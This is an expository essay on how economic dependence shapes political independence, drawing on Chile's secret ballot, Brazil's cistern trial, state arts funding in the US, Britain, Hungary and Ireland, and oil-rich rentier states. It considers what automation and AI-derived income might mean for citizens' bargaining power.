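Parliament also created a kind of support that left people's votes alone. From 1909, poor people over 70 could draw a pension of up to five shillings a week, and the law said that drawing it did not affect their right to vote. A pensioner could be just as dependent on public money as a man on poor relief. But Parliament had given her a right to hers, and he had to persuade the local officials who controlled his. (As a woman she could not yet vote in parliamentary elections, though some women could vote in local ones.)

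### Tenants' votes in Chile

A government can keep dependent voters' ballots secret instead of excluding those voters. The economist David Ricardo argued for this in the 1820s, calling it a cruel mockery to give a man a vote when his landlord could ruin him for using it. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) tested the idea with evidence from Chile, which made its ballot effectively secret in 1958.

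Many workers on large Chilean farms were *inquilinos*, who lived permanently on the estate. Their conditions were poor but better than those of migrant labourers or nitrate workers. Baland and Robinson argue that this difference gave landlords control. Suppose life on the estate is worth $1,000 a year more to a worker than his next-best option. The landlord can demand anything the worker minds less than losing $1,000, including his vote, without paying him extra. An independent farmer has no such advantage to lose, so a party would have to pay him directly for his vote.

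Before 1958, each party in Chile printed its own ballot papers, and voters had to ask for the one they wanted, so landlords could easily find out which paper a worker had used. The new law put all the parties on a single official paper. During the debate, a Socialist senator said, to laughter from the Conservatives, that his party would have had 18 senators instead of 9 under a secret ballot, and that the number of Conservative senators from one rural region corresponded to the number of inquilinos (tenant laborers) on farms owned by Conservatives there.

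Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. Right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were numerous and by 16.2 points where they were few. In 1957, the right won about 6 points more of the vote in a municipality with one standard deviation more inquilinos than average than in an otherwise similar one, but that difference had disappeared by 1965.

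The right was losing support across Chile in these years, partly to the Christian Democrats, and many new voters had registered. Baland and Robinson could not observe how individual inquilinos voted, and some of their results weaken when they allow each province to change in its own way. But they found the same pattern under several assumptions about who had registered. The number of inquilinos also predicted the vote much better than the amount of land in large farms did, and big cattle ranches with few resident workers did not deliver many votes.

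In *Land and Politics*, Bellemare describes a follow-up study in which land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in areas where these ties between landlords and workers were common. Before the reform, buyers had apparently been paying for control of the workers' votes as well as for the land.

A secret ballot hides a worker's vote, but Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still see who joins a union or a demonstration and can threaten to dismiss them for it. One Chilean landlord could expel workers' guests as well as the workers themselves, and anyone seen visiting a worker's home would have to explain himself to the owner.

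### Water tanks in Brazil

Brazil's fully electronic voting makes individual votes hard to check, yet many poor Brazilians still exchange political support for favours, a practice political scientists call clientelism. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) studied it in the dry north-east, where 21% of the people they surveyed had asked a local candidate for a private benefit during the 2012 election year. A third of the requests were for healthcare and a quarter were for water. Politicians granted about half of all requests.

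Nearly half of the voters showed their loyalty in public by wearing a candidate's sticker or shirt, hanging a flag on the house, painting a wall or displaying his colours at a rally. This was risky, because the other side might win and remember who had supported whom. People did it more often where droughts had been worse, which suggests that need was part of the reason.

The researchers worked with a Brazilian charity that builds cisterns, concrete tanks that collect rain from the roof. Each cost about $1,000 and held 16,000 litres. The study covered 1,308 households without piped drinking water or a cistern, in 425 neighbourhoods, and the researchers randomly chose 189 of those neighbourhoods to receive cisterns. Local politicians had no say in the choice, so the families had no reason to feel indebted to them.

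Households in the chosen neighbourhoods became 3 percentage points less likely to ask politicians for private benefits, a fall of 17%. The effect came entirely from people who were probably already in a clientelist relationship, judging by whether they talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign. Their requests fell by 10.9 points, or 38%. The overall drop remained when the researchers left out requests for water, so families that no longer had to ask politicians for water were apparently also less likely to ask for other help, such as medicine.

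Brazil assigns each voter to a particular voting machine, and a single school may contain several. The researchers also compared machines in the same building that served different numbers of people from the chosen neighbourhoods. They estimated that being offered a cistern made a person about 10 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. Incumbents lost votes because they have the most favours to give. In the year after the election, politicians in office granted requests to 3.9% of the people surveyed, compared with 0.4% for those out of office.

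This is strong evidence that property can weaken a patron's hold, because households were chosen at random to receive cisterns. The comparison probably understates the effect of owning a cistern, since about a third of the chosen households had not received theirs by late 2012 and a fifth of the others had got one elsewhere. In a reply to a 2023 comment on the study, Bobonis and colleagues reported that other researchers had reproduced their results.

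The voting estimate is less certain than the estimate for requests, because the researchers had to infer individual choices from each voting machine's totals. They built only about 14 cisterns per municipality, too few for a mayor to notice. But if the government gave everyone a cistern, politicians might offer other favors instead, such as hospital appointments. The study also cannot show whether voters who no longer depended on their mayor got a better one.

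### What automation would change

Patrons in all these cases wanted something from their dependants. Highland chiefs wanted fighters, Chilean landlords wanted votes and Brazilian mayors wanted re-election. An owner with automated guards might not care what his dependants thought as long as they could not tax him, and might let them say whatever they liked. They would then be like Roman clients after AD 14, who had little reason to hide their opinions because nobody needed their votes. Where votes still counted, the owner would have a much stronger reason to control them, since most voters would want a larger share of his income.

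Many inquilinos still lived on their landlords' estates in 1965, so a secret ballot can free people's votes even while they remain dependent. Automation would not prevent anyone from voting on paper in a closed booth, but AI could help patrons guess how people voted. Suppose software inferred votes from people's messages, friends and purchases, and was right nine times out of ten. If a patron cut off everyone it marked as disloyal, a loyal client would have a one-in-ten chance of losing support and a disloyal client a nine-in-ten chance. If that support were worth $40,000 a year, voting against the patron would cost a client an average of $32,000 a year. A basic income owed to everyone would protect voters better than secrecy would.

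Having many customers would also protect people less if the customers all got their money from the same place. A singer with 2,000 fans who each pay her $20 a year can offend any one of them and lose only $20 a year. But if they all live on a basic income, a government that cuts it could ruin her without acting against her directly. Smith's jeweller was safer because his customers drew their rents from different estates.

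Leaving a patron would become harder for almost everyone. German princes competed for composers, and owners might still compete for a famous singer or a beloved nurse, but they would have little reason to compete for people whose company nobody particularly wanted. Moving abroad would be difficult too, because newcomers would bring another country no useful work or tax revenue, and would be an expense if it paid them a basic income. The inquilino who lost his place could at least look for work in the nitrate fields, while someone who lost a patron who was their only source of income would lose all of it.

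Automation might make it much easier to give people something to fall back on. A $1,000 cistern changed how Brazilian families dealt with politicians, even though the families remained poor. If machines made solar panels, water purifiers and medical equipment very cheap, a small grant could cover many of the needs that people now ask their mayor to meet. However, families without wages would need far more than a cistern, and a company that rented them the equipment would gain the kind of hold over them that mayors lost when families got cisterns.

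## Whether states can pay artists without steering them

Brazil's mayors had power over poor voters because they could choose whom to help. Governments that fund the arts also choose which playwrights, painters and poets to support, and some of these artists criticise them. Many artists cannot live on what the market pays for their work, so they depend on the state much as people without wages would. Arts funding is a small test of whether states can support people without steering them, because it supports a few thousand people in countries where most adults still work. But governments have funded artists in many ways, some of which left them much freer than others.

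A government can steer artists without banning anything. Suppose a novelist has a 40% chance of winning a €20,000 grant, and a novel that mocks the culture minister would cut her chance to 10%. Writing it would cost her €6,000 on average. The cost depends on who chooses the recipients and on what grounds. It also depends on how easily the government can stop paying, since a novelist with two years left on a grant has less to fear than one paid weekly.

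| Scheme | Who chose | On what grounds | How the money could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Theatre Project, 1935–39 | Government managers | Need, then skill | Congress could end it in a yearly spending law |
| Dutch BKR, 1949–87 | Local committees | Need and quality | The government could close the scheme |
| Arts Council England | The council, whose chair a minister appoints | Quality and published goals | The council can drop an organisation; ministers can cut the budget |
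| US National Endowment for the Arts | A chair whom the president appoints, advised by experts | Artistic merit, "decency" and, since 2025, the president's priorities | The agency can cancel a grant; Congress can cut the budget |
| Hungarian Academy of Arts, from 2011 | Existing members | Artistic standing and national commitment | Parliament could change the law |
| Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts | A random draw | Proof of being a professional artist | Payments end after three years, or earlier if the artist fails an audit |

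### Artists on the payroll

In 1935, the US government began to employ artists through the Works Progress Administration (WPA), its main public jobs programme during the Depression. The Federal Art Project hired painters and sculptors, who produced more than 100,000 easel paintings and about 2,500 murals. The Federal Theatre Project employed about 12,700 people at its peak. Most had to come from the relief rolls, so hiring depended more on need than on fame, but government managers decided which plays to stage.

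Harry Hopkins, who ran the WPA, promised a theatre that was "free, adult, uncensored". In January 1936, officials told the New York company not to portray foreign heads of state in a play about Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, and the project's New York director, Elmer Rice, resigned. In June 1937, the WPA postponed all new productions just before the first night of *The Cradle Will Rock*, a pro-union musical, and sent guards to the theatre. Officials blamed budget cuts. The company led its audience to another theatre, where the actors performed from seats in the audience.

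In 1938, a congressional committee investigated the Theatre Project for Communist influence. One member asked its director, Hallie Flanagan, whether the Elizabethan playwright Christopher Marlowe was a Communist. In June 1939, Congress passed a relief law that barred further spending on the project, although the project had received less than 1% of the WPA's money. President Roosevelt objected, but he signed the law because it also paid for millions of other relief jobs.

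The Federal Art Project survived until 1943, on condition that local sponsors paid a quarter of the cost. Its painters were also subject to political control. In 1940, the WPA's New York administrator ordered August Henkel's murals removed from an airfield after complaints that they contained Communist symbols, and workers burned most of them.

As employees, artists on the Federal Art Project could at least strike. In December 1936, police arrested 219 people who had occupied the project's New York offices to protest against layoffs. But strikes put little pressure on the government, because it had created the jobs to help the artists and saved money whenever they stopped working.

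### Buying what nobody ordered

From 1949, under a scheme later known as the BKR, Dutch municipalities bought work from artists who could not otherwise make a living from their art, instead of paying them for their time. Local committees that included artists judged whether the work was good enough. This left ministers little room to interfere, though artists still had to please the committee.

By the early 1980s, more than 3,000 artists were taking part, and the scheme cost more than 100 million guilders a year. It had filled public stores with hundreds of thousands of works, many of which no museum or office wanted to hang. The government closed the scheme in 1987 and put some of the money into grants and commissions. It then spent years giving away or selling much of the stockpile.

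Dutch artists were well organised. In 1969, some of them had occupied the room in the Rijksmuseum where Rembrandt's *Night Watch* hangs, to demand a say in arts policy. But they could not gain leverage by threatening to withhold their pictures, because the state was already running out of space to store them. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model of protest, the state placed almost no value on the artists' continued cooperation.

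### Keeping ministers at a distance

Britain tried to keep politicians out of arts funding decisions through the arm's-length principle, under which the government sets the arts budget and an independent body chooses who gets the money. The Arts Council of Great Britain began working this way in 1946. Its successor, Arts Council England, funds hundreds of organisations for several years at a time. Its staff assess applications against a published strategy, and the council makes the awards.

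A minister can still influence who gets funded without naming anyone. In February 2022, the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, instructed Arts Council England to move £24 million a year out of London. That November, the council dropped English National Opera from its list of regularly funded organisations and offered it money to leave the capital. Dorries's instruction had made it likely that some large London institution would lose its grant, though she did not choose which one. After singers and audiences protested, the council gave the company more money and more time to move.

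The council can also become cautious on its own initiative. In early 2024, it warned the organisations it funds about the "reputational risk" of activity that people might see as overtly political or activist. Artists objected, and the council soon rewrote the guidance. A theatre director who had read the first version might still have remembered it when choosing next season's plays.

The US National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), which Congress created in 1965, is closer to the government. Panels of experts recommend grants, but a chair appointed by the president has the final say. In 1990, the chair rejected four performance artists whom a panel had recommended, including Karen Finley, whose work dealt with sexual violence. That year, after an outcry over NEA-supported exhibitions of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe and Andres Serrano, Congress told the agency to consider "general standards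 of decency".

The four artists sued and received the value of their grants in a settlement, but the Supreme Court upheld the decency clause by eight votes to one in *NEA v. Finley* (1998). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the clause only added a factor for the agency to consider, and that the Court would face a different case if the NEA used grants to penalise disfavoured views. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the clause did disfavour some views and that the government was entitled to do this with its own money. By then, Congress had cut the NEA's budget by almost 40% and ended most grants to individual artists.

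### The NEA since 2025

The case O'Connor had set aside arose in 2025. On 20 January, President Trump signed an order against what he called gender ideology, and the NEA began requiring applicants to certify that they would not use federal money to promote it. Four arts groups sued in March. *Judges press NEA on 'gender ideology' grant penalty* (Schrader, 2026) reports that the agency soon dropped the requirement but then adopted a policy of counting such content against an application. Judge William Smith blocked the policy in September 2025, finding that it "promises to penalize artists based on their speech".

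At an appeal hearing in Boston on 7 October 2026, the government's lawyer conceded that promoting gender ideology could only hurt an application to the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA). One judge asked about a hypothetical president who named ten groups that always voted against him and told the NEA to penalise all their members. The lawyer said she did not think the government would defend that. But she denied that Congress had designed the NEA to insulate its decisions from political pressure, and described the agency as a patron of the arts.

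News outlets had reported no decision on the appeal by early December. Schrader cites the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the groups, as saying that some organisations have already scaled back projects with transgender characters. These organisations could lose money by waiting to learn whether the policy was legal.

The NEA also withdrew grants it had already awarded. On 2 May 2025, hours after the president proposed abolishing the agency, it began emailing hundreds of organisations to cancel their funding, and told them it was now favouring the president's priorities. Courts can sometimes undo such decisions. In May 2026, a federal judge ruled that mass grant terminations by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency were unlawful, as ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported. But a theatre that has already cancelled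 its season and dismissed its actors cannot easily use money that arrives a year late.

Courts have much less power over the size of the NEA's budget. The agency received $207 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the president has asked Congress to cut this to $29 million for 2027. If Congress agreed, the arts groups could have little money left to apply for even if they won their appeal.

### Hungary's two systems

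Communist Hungary had no arm's-length body to protect artists from politicians. György Aczél, who oversaw culture for the leader János Kádár, classed work as supported, tolerated or banned. A supported novelist could expect large print runs, prizes and perhaps a better flat. A tolerated one might publish a small edition without help, and a banned one could not publish legally.

Officials did not publish the exact boundaries, and they moved them from time to time. Writers who wanted to stay out of trouble had to guess where the boundaries were, and it was safest to write less than the censor might have allowed. In *The Velvet Prison* (1987), the dissident Miklós Haraszti argued that state artists came to censor themselves willingly, because the state gave them an income, an audience and a respected place in society.

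In 2011, Viktor Orbán's government turned a private association of mostly conservative artists into the Hungarian Academy of Arts, a self-governing body recognised in Hungary's new constitution. The academy's members chose new members and received a monthly allowance for life. Its president, György Fekete, said that members needed a clear commitment to the nation as well as artistic merit. The academy also took over Budapest's main public exhibition hall and gained influence over state arts grants.

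An academician with a lifelong allowance could criticise the government with little to fear. But the government had already chosen which group of artists would receive the allowance and elect their own successors. Secure payments protect the independence of the people who receive them, but do not help those who were never likely to be chosen.

### Ireland's lottery

Ireland chose the recipients of its basic income for arts workers mostly by lottery. In 2020, a government taskforce on helping the arts recover from the pandemic recommended the payment, and the culture minister, Catherine Martin of the Green Party, secured a three-year pilot called the Basic Income for the Arts. According to Feldkircher and O’Donnell (2024), in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, more than 9,000 people applied in the spring of 2022, and officials judged 8,206 of them eligible. A random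 draw assigned 2,000 of the eligible applicants to receive €325 a week and 1,000 to a control group, whose members each received €650 a year for answering surveys.

Recipients could do other work, and nobody judged the quality of their art. They paid tax on the money, and it counted as earnings if they claimed means-tested benefits. The department kept their names secret, partly so that other funders and employers would not treat them better or worse for receiving the payment.

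Both groups answered the same survey every six months. To estimate the payment's effect, the researchers measured how much the recipients' answers had changed since October 2022 and subtracted the change in the control group's. For example, recipients cut their work outside the arts from 8.4 to 6.4 hours a week by October 2023, while the control group increased theirs from 9.6 to 10.3. The estimated effect was a fall of 2.7 hours a week.

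After a year, recipients were spending almost 8 hours a week more on their art than they would have without the payment, including 3.5 hours making work. They also spent an extra €550 a month, nearly 40% of the payment, on materials, workspace and other costs of their practice. They were poor or depressed less often, but still more often than other Irish people.

| October 2023 | Recipients | Control group | Estimated effect, in percentage points | General population |
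|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford at least two of 11 basic items | 33% | 54% | −20.2 | 17.3% |
| Had difficulty making ends meet | 48% | 67% | −18.8 | 48% |
| Had felt depressed or downhearted in the past four weeks | 62% | 74% | −6 | 32.4% |

The estimated effect on depression is only half the gap between the groups because the control group was already more depressed in the first survey. People took that survey after learning the result of the draw, so losing may have caused some of the initial difference. If so, subtracting that difference removes part of the payment's real effect. The groups also differed because 408 people declined a place in the control group, compared with 27 who declined the payment, and the department drew replacements.

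A more serious weakness is that the artists reported their own hours, spending and moods. Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that participants had an incentive to give answers that would keep the scheme going. But very few dropped out, and the effects lasted. By the second year, recipients were spending 11 hours a week more on their art than the control group, according to the Irish government's press release *Basic Income for the Arts*. *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2025) found a smaller increase of 3.9 hours among artists who received a guaranteed income in New York State, compared with similar applicants who had missed out.

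In both the one-year and two-year results, the payment had no noticeable effect on the price of artists' commissions or on how likely they were to do unpaid work. Someone with another income can afford to refuse a bad offer, but a festival that offered a recipient €300 could find another musician who would accept it, since most Irish artists were not in the scheme. If every artist had received the payment, more of them might have held out for better pay.

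### Where €1.39 came from

In 2025, the Irish government published a cost-benefit analysis of the Basic Income for the Arts pilot by the consultancy Alma Economics. Its main finding was that society received €1.39 for every €1 of public money. The yearly costs in gov.ie's press release *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* add up to about €114 million, although the release gives the total as €105 million. Tax receipts of €36 million and welfare savings of €6 million reduced the net cost to €72 million. The benefits were about €100 million.

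| Benefit over three years | € million |
|---|---|
| Better psychological wellbeing | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra income from the arts | 21.8 |
| Lost income from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the extra income | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **100.4** |

Artists earned more from art but lost nearly as much by working less in other jobs. The analysts estimated the value to audiences from what people say they would pay for culture. Gains in wellbeing made up about 80% of the total benefits, at roughly €13,300 per recipient per year. Without them, the benefits would be 28 cents for every €1 of cost.

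Feeling less anxious is a real benefit and belongs in an assessment of an income scheme. But it has no market price, so the result depends heavily on the value the analysts chose. If they overvalued wellbeing by more than about half, the scheme cost more than it was worth. The figure is also little reason to pay artists in particular, because the same money might have relieved just as much anxiety among cleaners or carers.

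The press release also says that recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 less from other work. For 2,000 people over three years, that would be a net gain of about €16 million, but the table shows less than €3 million. The analysts may have measured income differently in the two calculations.

### What the surveys left out

None of the 19 indicators in the first-year report concerned political independence. The surveys recorded how many works each artist had finished, but the report does not compare how many recipients and non-recipients criticised a government policy, turned down a sponsor or abandoned a project for fear of offending someone. *What happens when you give artists free money* (Sanders and Piggott, 2026) praises the trial's rigour but lists other omissions, such as homelessness, education and use of health services.

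Researchers could have tested artists' independence with the two groups they already had, by asking both whether they had avoided a political subject because of money, or by giving independent readers samples of their work without saying who received the payment. But a comparison with the control group would have shown only whether an unconditional income made artists bolder. The researchers would also have needed a third group, given the same money by a grants panel, to find out whether a lottery leaves artists freer than a panel does.

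The results give some indirect reasons to expect more independence. Recipients had an extra 11 hours a week for their own work and were over nine percentage points more likely to be able to live from art alone. But they were no less likely than other artists to apply for arts grants, so many may still have wanted to please a grant panel. They could have used the extra time to make work that criticised the government or to write better grant applications.

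### From pilot to permanent scheme

Martin lost her seat in the November 2024 election, and the Greens left government. Her successor, Patrick O'Donovan of the centre-right Fine Gael party, extended the pilot by six months, to February 2026, and the government then announced a permanent scheme, which again pays 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. One of its official aims is to "safeguard freedom of expression", according to gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*.

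The government still chooses recipients at random, without testing applicants' income or judging their merit. In its answers to applicants' questions, the department says a draw gives every eligible artist an equal chance and "minimises human bias" (gov.ie, *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026*, 2026).

But to enter the draw, applicants have to show that they are professional artists. Most need three pieces of evidence, at least two of which must show activity in Ireland. The evidence can include an Arts Council grant, representation by a gallery, a press review or membership of a professional body. This favours artists whom other institutions have already recognised. If a funding panel refused to support political theatre, for example, actors who work in it could find it harder to qualify. Artists without such recognition can use other evidence, though. A writer whom no festival invited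 could submit proof of royalties and studio rent, along with a tax return.

Recipients must prove their eligibility each year, answer surveys, and keep evidence for their answers. If they fail to, the department can remove them and may demand its money back. These checks do not concern the content of anyone's art, but an official who disliked a recipient could examine her paperwork more closely than other people's.

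The department also publishes recipients' names, which it kept secret during the pilot. Publication lets journalists check that ministers have not rewarded their friends, but it also lets ministers, employers and other funders see which artists are living on public money. Some artists were more immediately worried that EU rules could make their personal tax and welfare numbers public, The Irish Times reported in *Artists fear data protection risk due to new rules around basic income* (2026).

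More than 10,000 people applied to the Irish scheme in the spring of 2026. By 4 December, the department had selected 1,247 of the 2,000 recipients, according to Baker's *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* (2026). It had rejected 150 of 166 appeals and would fill the remaining places after deciding the other 16. Unsuccessful applicants called the process "prejudicial" and "maddening" in The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). They had five working days to appeal, and could do so only on the ground that officials had not followed the procedure.

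Baker, a basic income campaigner, complains that the "permanent" scheme is just as temporary for each artist as the pilot was. Someone who receives the payment from 2026 to 2029 cannot enter the next draw and has to wait until the round that begins in 2034. This rule makes artists less secure but more independent, because recipients who could apply for renewal might try to please whoever controlled it.

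### Whether chance removes steering

The draw removes the kind of steering in the novelist example. Once she has proved she is eligible, mocking the minister does not change her chance of being selected. If she wins, nobody reviews her next book before paying her. By comparison, a government critic who applies to the NEA has to worry about both the panel and the chair.

The government can still end the scheme for everyone. Three years of payments are worth about €51,000. Suppose a recipient's play about the prime minister makes the government 0.01 percentage points more likely to cancel them all immediately. Her expected loss is about €5, so a selfish artist would go ahead. But the expected loss across all 2,000 recipients is about €10,000, so the others might ask her to wait until after the budget.

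The pressure would therefore be much weaker than under individual grants, and it would come mostly from other artists and the organisations that represent them. It would be stronger if the government were already looking for a reason to close the scheme. Congress cut off the Federal Theatre Project's money in this way, punishing the whole project for a small number of its plays, and choosing artists by lottery would not have prevented that.

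Politicians may also want to replace the draw with a method they can influence. In June 2026, Joe Cooney, a Fine Gael member of parliament, worried that random selection might put artists in rural counties such as Clare at a disadvantage (Flynn, 2026, *Cooney presses Minister on protecting Clare’s creative community*). A draw treats a painter in Clare the same as one in Dublin, and the department checks that the people selected resemble the applicants as a whole. A quota for each county would give politicians something to bargain over, and other groups could then ask for quotas too.

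The government could easily end the Irish scheme, even though it is called permanent, because it depends on money included in each year's budget. *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) lists €18.27 million for 2026 and €34.4 million for a full year of payments in 2027. Under the scheme's guidelines, eligibility does not entitle an artist to payment, so future artists have no claim on the scheme.

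### What artists could do about cuts

Irish artists had some influence when the pilot was due to end. The National Campaign for the Arts called on supporters to lobby politicians, and the artists' union Praxis asked for all eligible artists to receive inflation-linked payments with no time limit. *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025), by members of the basic income network BIEN, reports that 97% of respondents to a public consultation wanted the scheme made permanent. People who cared about the arts were probably more likely to respond. Nearly half of the respondents also thought payments should depend on need.

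The campaigners kept the scheme going after its founder lost power, but they got little of what Praxis had asked for. The new scheme has the same number of places as in 2022 and the same weekly payment, which inflation makes worth less every year. The artists had public sympathy and a trial with good results, and were asking for well under a thousandth of government spending. The government could easily agree to a small scheme, and refusing a large one did it little harm.

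American arts groups relied on the courts instead. The NEA dropped its certificate soon after four of them sued. NCAC's *Clear as Mud* (2026) describes a brief that the National Coalition Against Censorship and several writers' organisations filed in June 2026 to support the four groups' case. The groups' power came from the First Amendment, which protects speech even if nobody would pay for it. A small theatre could use it against the federal government without having anything the government wanted, but it needed lawyers who would work for free and a government prepared to obey judges.

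None of these artists could do much damage by stopping work. The Dutch state already had too many paintings, and Congress saved money when the Federal Theatre closed. English National Opera did better than most because its audience complained when it was in danger. An unknown poet may need the money more but would find it hard to get that kind of support.

A basic income for everyone would avoid some of the Irish scheme's problems. Nobody would have to prove that she was an artist, and a minister would learn nothing from a list of recipients. A basic income would also have far more defenders, because the Irish scheme pays only 2,000 people and its thousands of unsuccessful applicants have no payment to protect.

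## Whether governments support people whose taxes they do not need

Some governments live on oil revenue and have little need of their citizens' taxes. Kuwait, for example, charges its citizens no income tax. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because its government lives on income from a resource much as a landlord lives on rent. Some citizens of rentier states get very little from their governments, but others get free schooling, free healthcare and a secure job, which suggests that governments don't look after people only for the sake of their taxes.

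Researchers have two rival theories about what a ruler does with oil money. According to rentier state theory, which Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed in *The Rentier State* (1987), he spends it on generous benefits to keep people from opposing him. According to the other theory, he keeps the money, because he gains little from healthy, educated workers if he doesn't tax their wages, and educated people are better at organising against him. The intelligence curse is this second theory applied to income from AI.

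Each theory has a country that fits it. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades took power, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle controls the oil money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. (Infant mortality leaves out children who die after their first birthday, so comparing like with like would make the gap in 2010 even wider.)

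### Why Oman built schools

After prospectors found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said bin Taimur refused to share the money. He thought schools would produce rebels, and told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". His 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

Rebels in Oman's southern region of Dhofar had been fighting Sultan Said since 1965. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to overthrow the whole government, and by 1970 a second group was attacking targets in the rest of the country. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Within days, the new sultan ordered schools and clinics. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also strengthened the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976. Oil income was rising fast enough to pay for both the army and the new services.

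British diplomatic records suggest that Qaboos saw rapid development as essential to his government's survival. But Oman is only one country, and British advisers had a lot of influence there.

### Oil states under threat

Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern around the world. They used ratings of how seriously movements outside normal politics threatened each government, and counted a country as oil-rich if it received at least $500 per person a year from oil. For each threatened country, they used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the threat, based on the country's own earlier record and on trends in unthreatened countries.

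In oil-rich countries where a movement wanted to take over the central government, Eibl and Hertog found that secondary school enrolment was an estimated 15 percentage points higher than their model predicted. This would be the effect if, for instance, the model predicted that 40% of teenagers would attend secondary school over the next 15 years and 55% actually did. Access to healthcare and basic education also became more equal, though the results for primary school enrolment were mixed.

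Countries without much oil showed no consistent improvement. A threatened ruler there might have to tax the rich or cut the army to pay for schools. Separatist movements did not reliably make rulers of oil-rich countries more generous either, perhaps because new clinics do not satisfy people who want independence.

Threats do not arise at random, so something else about the threatened countries could explain part of the improvement. But a second statistical method gave similar results, and so did excluding the Middle East and North Africa. The effect came from left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog had data on too few religious and fascist movements to draw firm conclusions about them. They also found that governments became more repressive after a threat, so rulers seem to have used benefits alongside force.

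### When the threat fades

The earlier formula for selfish owners who fear a revolt also explains this result. A selfish ruler will pay for schools only when rebels have a good chance of overthrowing him.

Small payments may be worse for a ruler than none. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent conflict more effectively than transfers to local governments.

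Oman's government still provides generous services, including schools, even though Qaboos beat the rebels and left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. The revolt model does not easily explain this, because it assumes that a ruling elite stops paying as soon as the danger passes. Eibl and Hertog argue that benefits are hard to withdraw once people have them, because a cut gives opponents something to unite against. Omanis could still put pressure on the government decades later. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs.

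Oman's government has kept supporting its people for half a century after a rebellion, but Omanis have been able to rebel again throughout that time. A ruler with automated police could cut benefits without worrying about how people would react. Oman's history is not direct evidence of what such a ruler would do, although a 50-year habit of support might continue for a while without the threat of rebellion.

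### Public jobs and Kuwait's parliament

Gulf governments provide much of their support as jobs. In Kuwait, roughly four out of five working citizens are on the public payroll, often in offices with more staff than the work requires, while foreigners hold most private-sector jobs. A public salary gives the state more control over a person than a cash payment would, because a manager can promote, transfer or dismiss the employee.

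A government job can also give a citizen bargaining power if her work matters, because she can withhold it. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers went on strike for three days over planned changes to their pay and cut the country's oil production by more than half. A clerk in an overstaffed ministry has less leverage because the government can more easily do without her work.

Kuwaitis also had an elected parliament, the National Assembly. Its members could question ministers and vote them out of office, and they regularly pressed the government to raise public pay or write off citizens' debts. The emir chose the prime minister, so voters could not choose their government, but through the assembly they could make it hard for the government to ignore them.

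In May 2024, Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026) reported in June that the constitutional court had left in force the law suspending the Assembly's internal rules. In September, the country's highest appeal court sentenced many former Assembly members to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

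Emirs had closed the Assembly twice before, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. Kuwaitis lost the vote for several years each time but kept their public jobs and free healthcare. However, they could expect the Assembly to return, and its members might have punished ministers who had cut benefits in the meantime.

A government can also reduce the number of people it has to support. In August 2026, Kuwait's cabinet approved changes that widened the grounds for revoking citizenship and took away naturalised citizens' political rights (The National, *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights*, 2026). Under the new decree, naturalised citizens may not vote or stand for election (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026). A separate campaign has stripped thousands of people of their citizenship (Euronews, *الكويت تشدد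 قانون الجنسية*, 2026). The government says the withdrawals target fraud and dual nationality.

Oil money changes a citizen's financial value to the state. A country that taxes wages usually gains revenue when a working adult becomes a citizen. In Kuwait, a new citizen brings in no income tax and has a claim to a job, a housing loan and a pension. Other citizens may not object to revoking that person's citizenship, since his share could go to them. A fully automated country that paid every citizen a dividend would give its government and voters the same reason to limit the number of citizens.

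Citizens who remain entitled to state benefits may still have little say in what they get. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris chose between different subsidies and types of public spending, and their choices showed a clear ranking of the benefits they valued. They have few ways to press the government for the ones they prefer. Qatar held its first election for two-thirds of its legislative council in 2021, and a referendum abolished those elections in 2024.

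### Where oil differs from machines

Oil states usually own their oil, and nobody can move an oilfield to a country with lower taxes. Private companies own most AI systems and can build new data centres where taxes are lower. A government that relied on taxes from those companies could become dependent on their owners, who might want it to spend less on everyone else. In that respect, its citizens would be worse off than those of an oil state such as Oman.

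Drago and Laine's point that oil wells need workers applies to armies too, since Qaboos needed soldiers to fight the rebels. Citizens of oil states can also look for work abroad, because most of the world still pays for labour.

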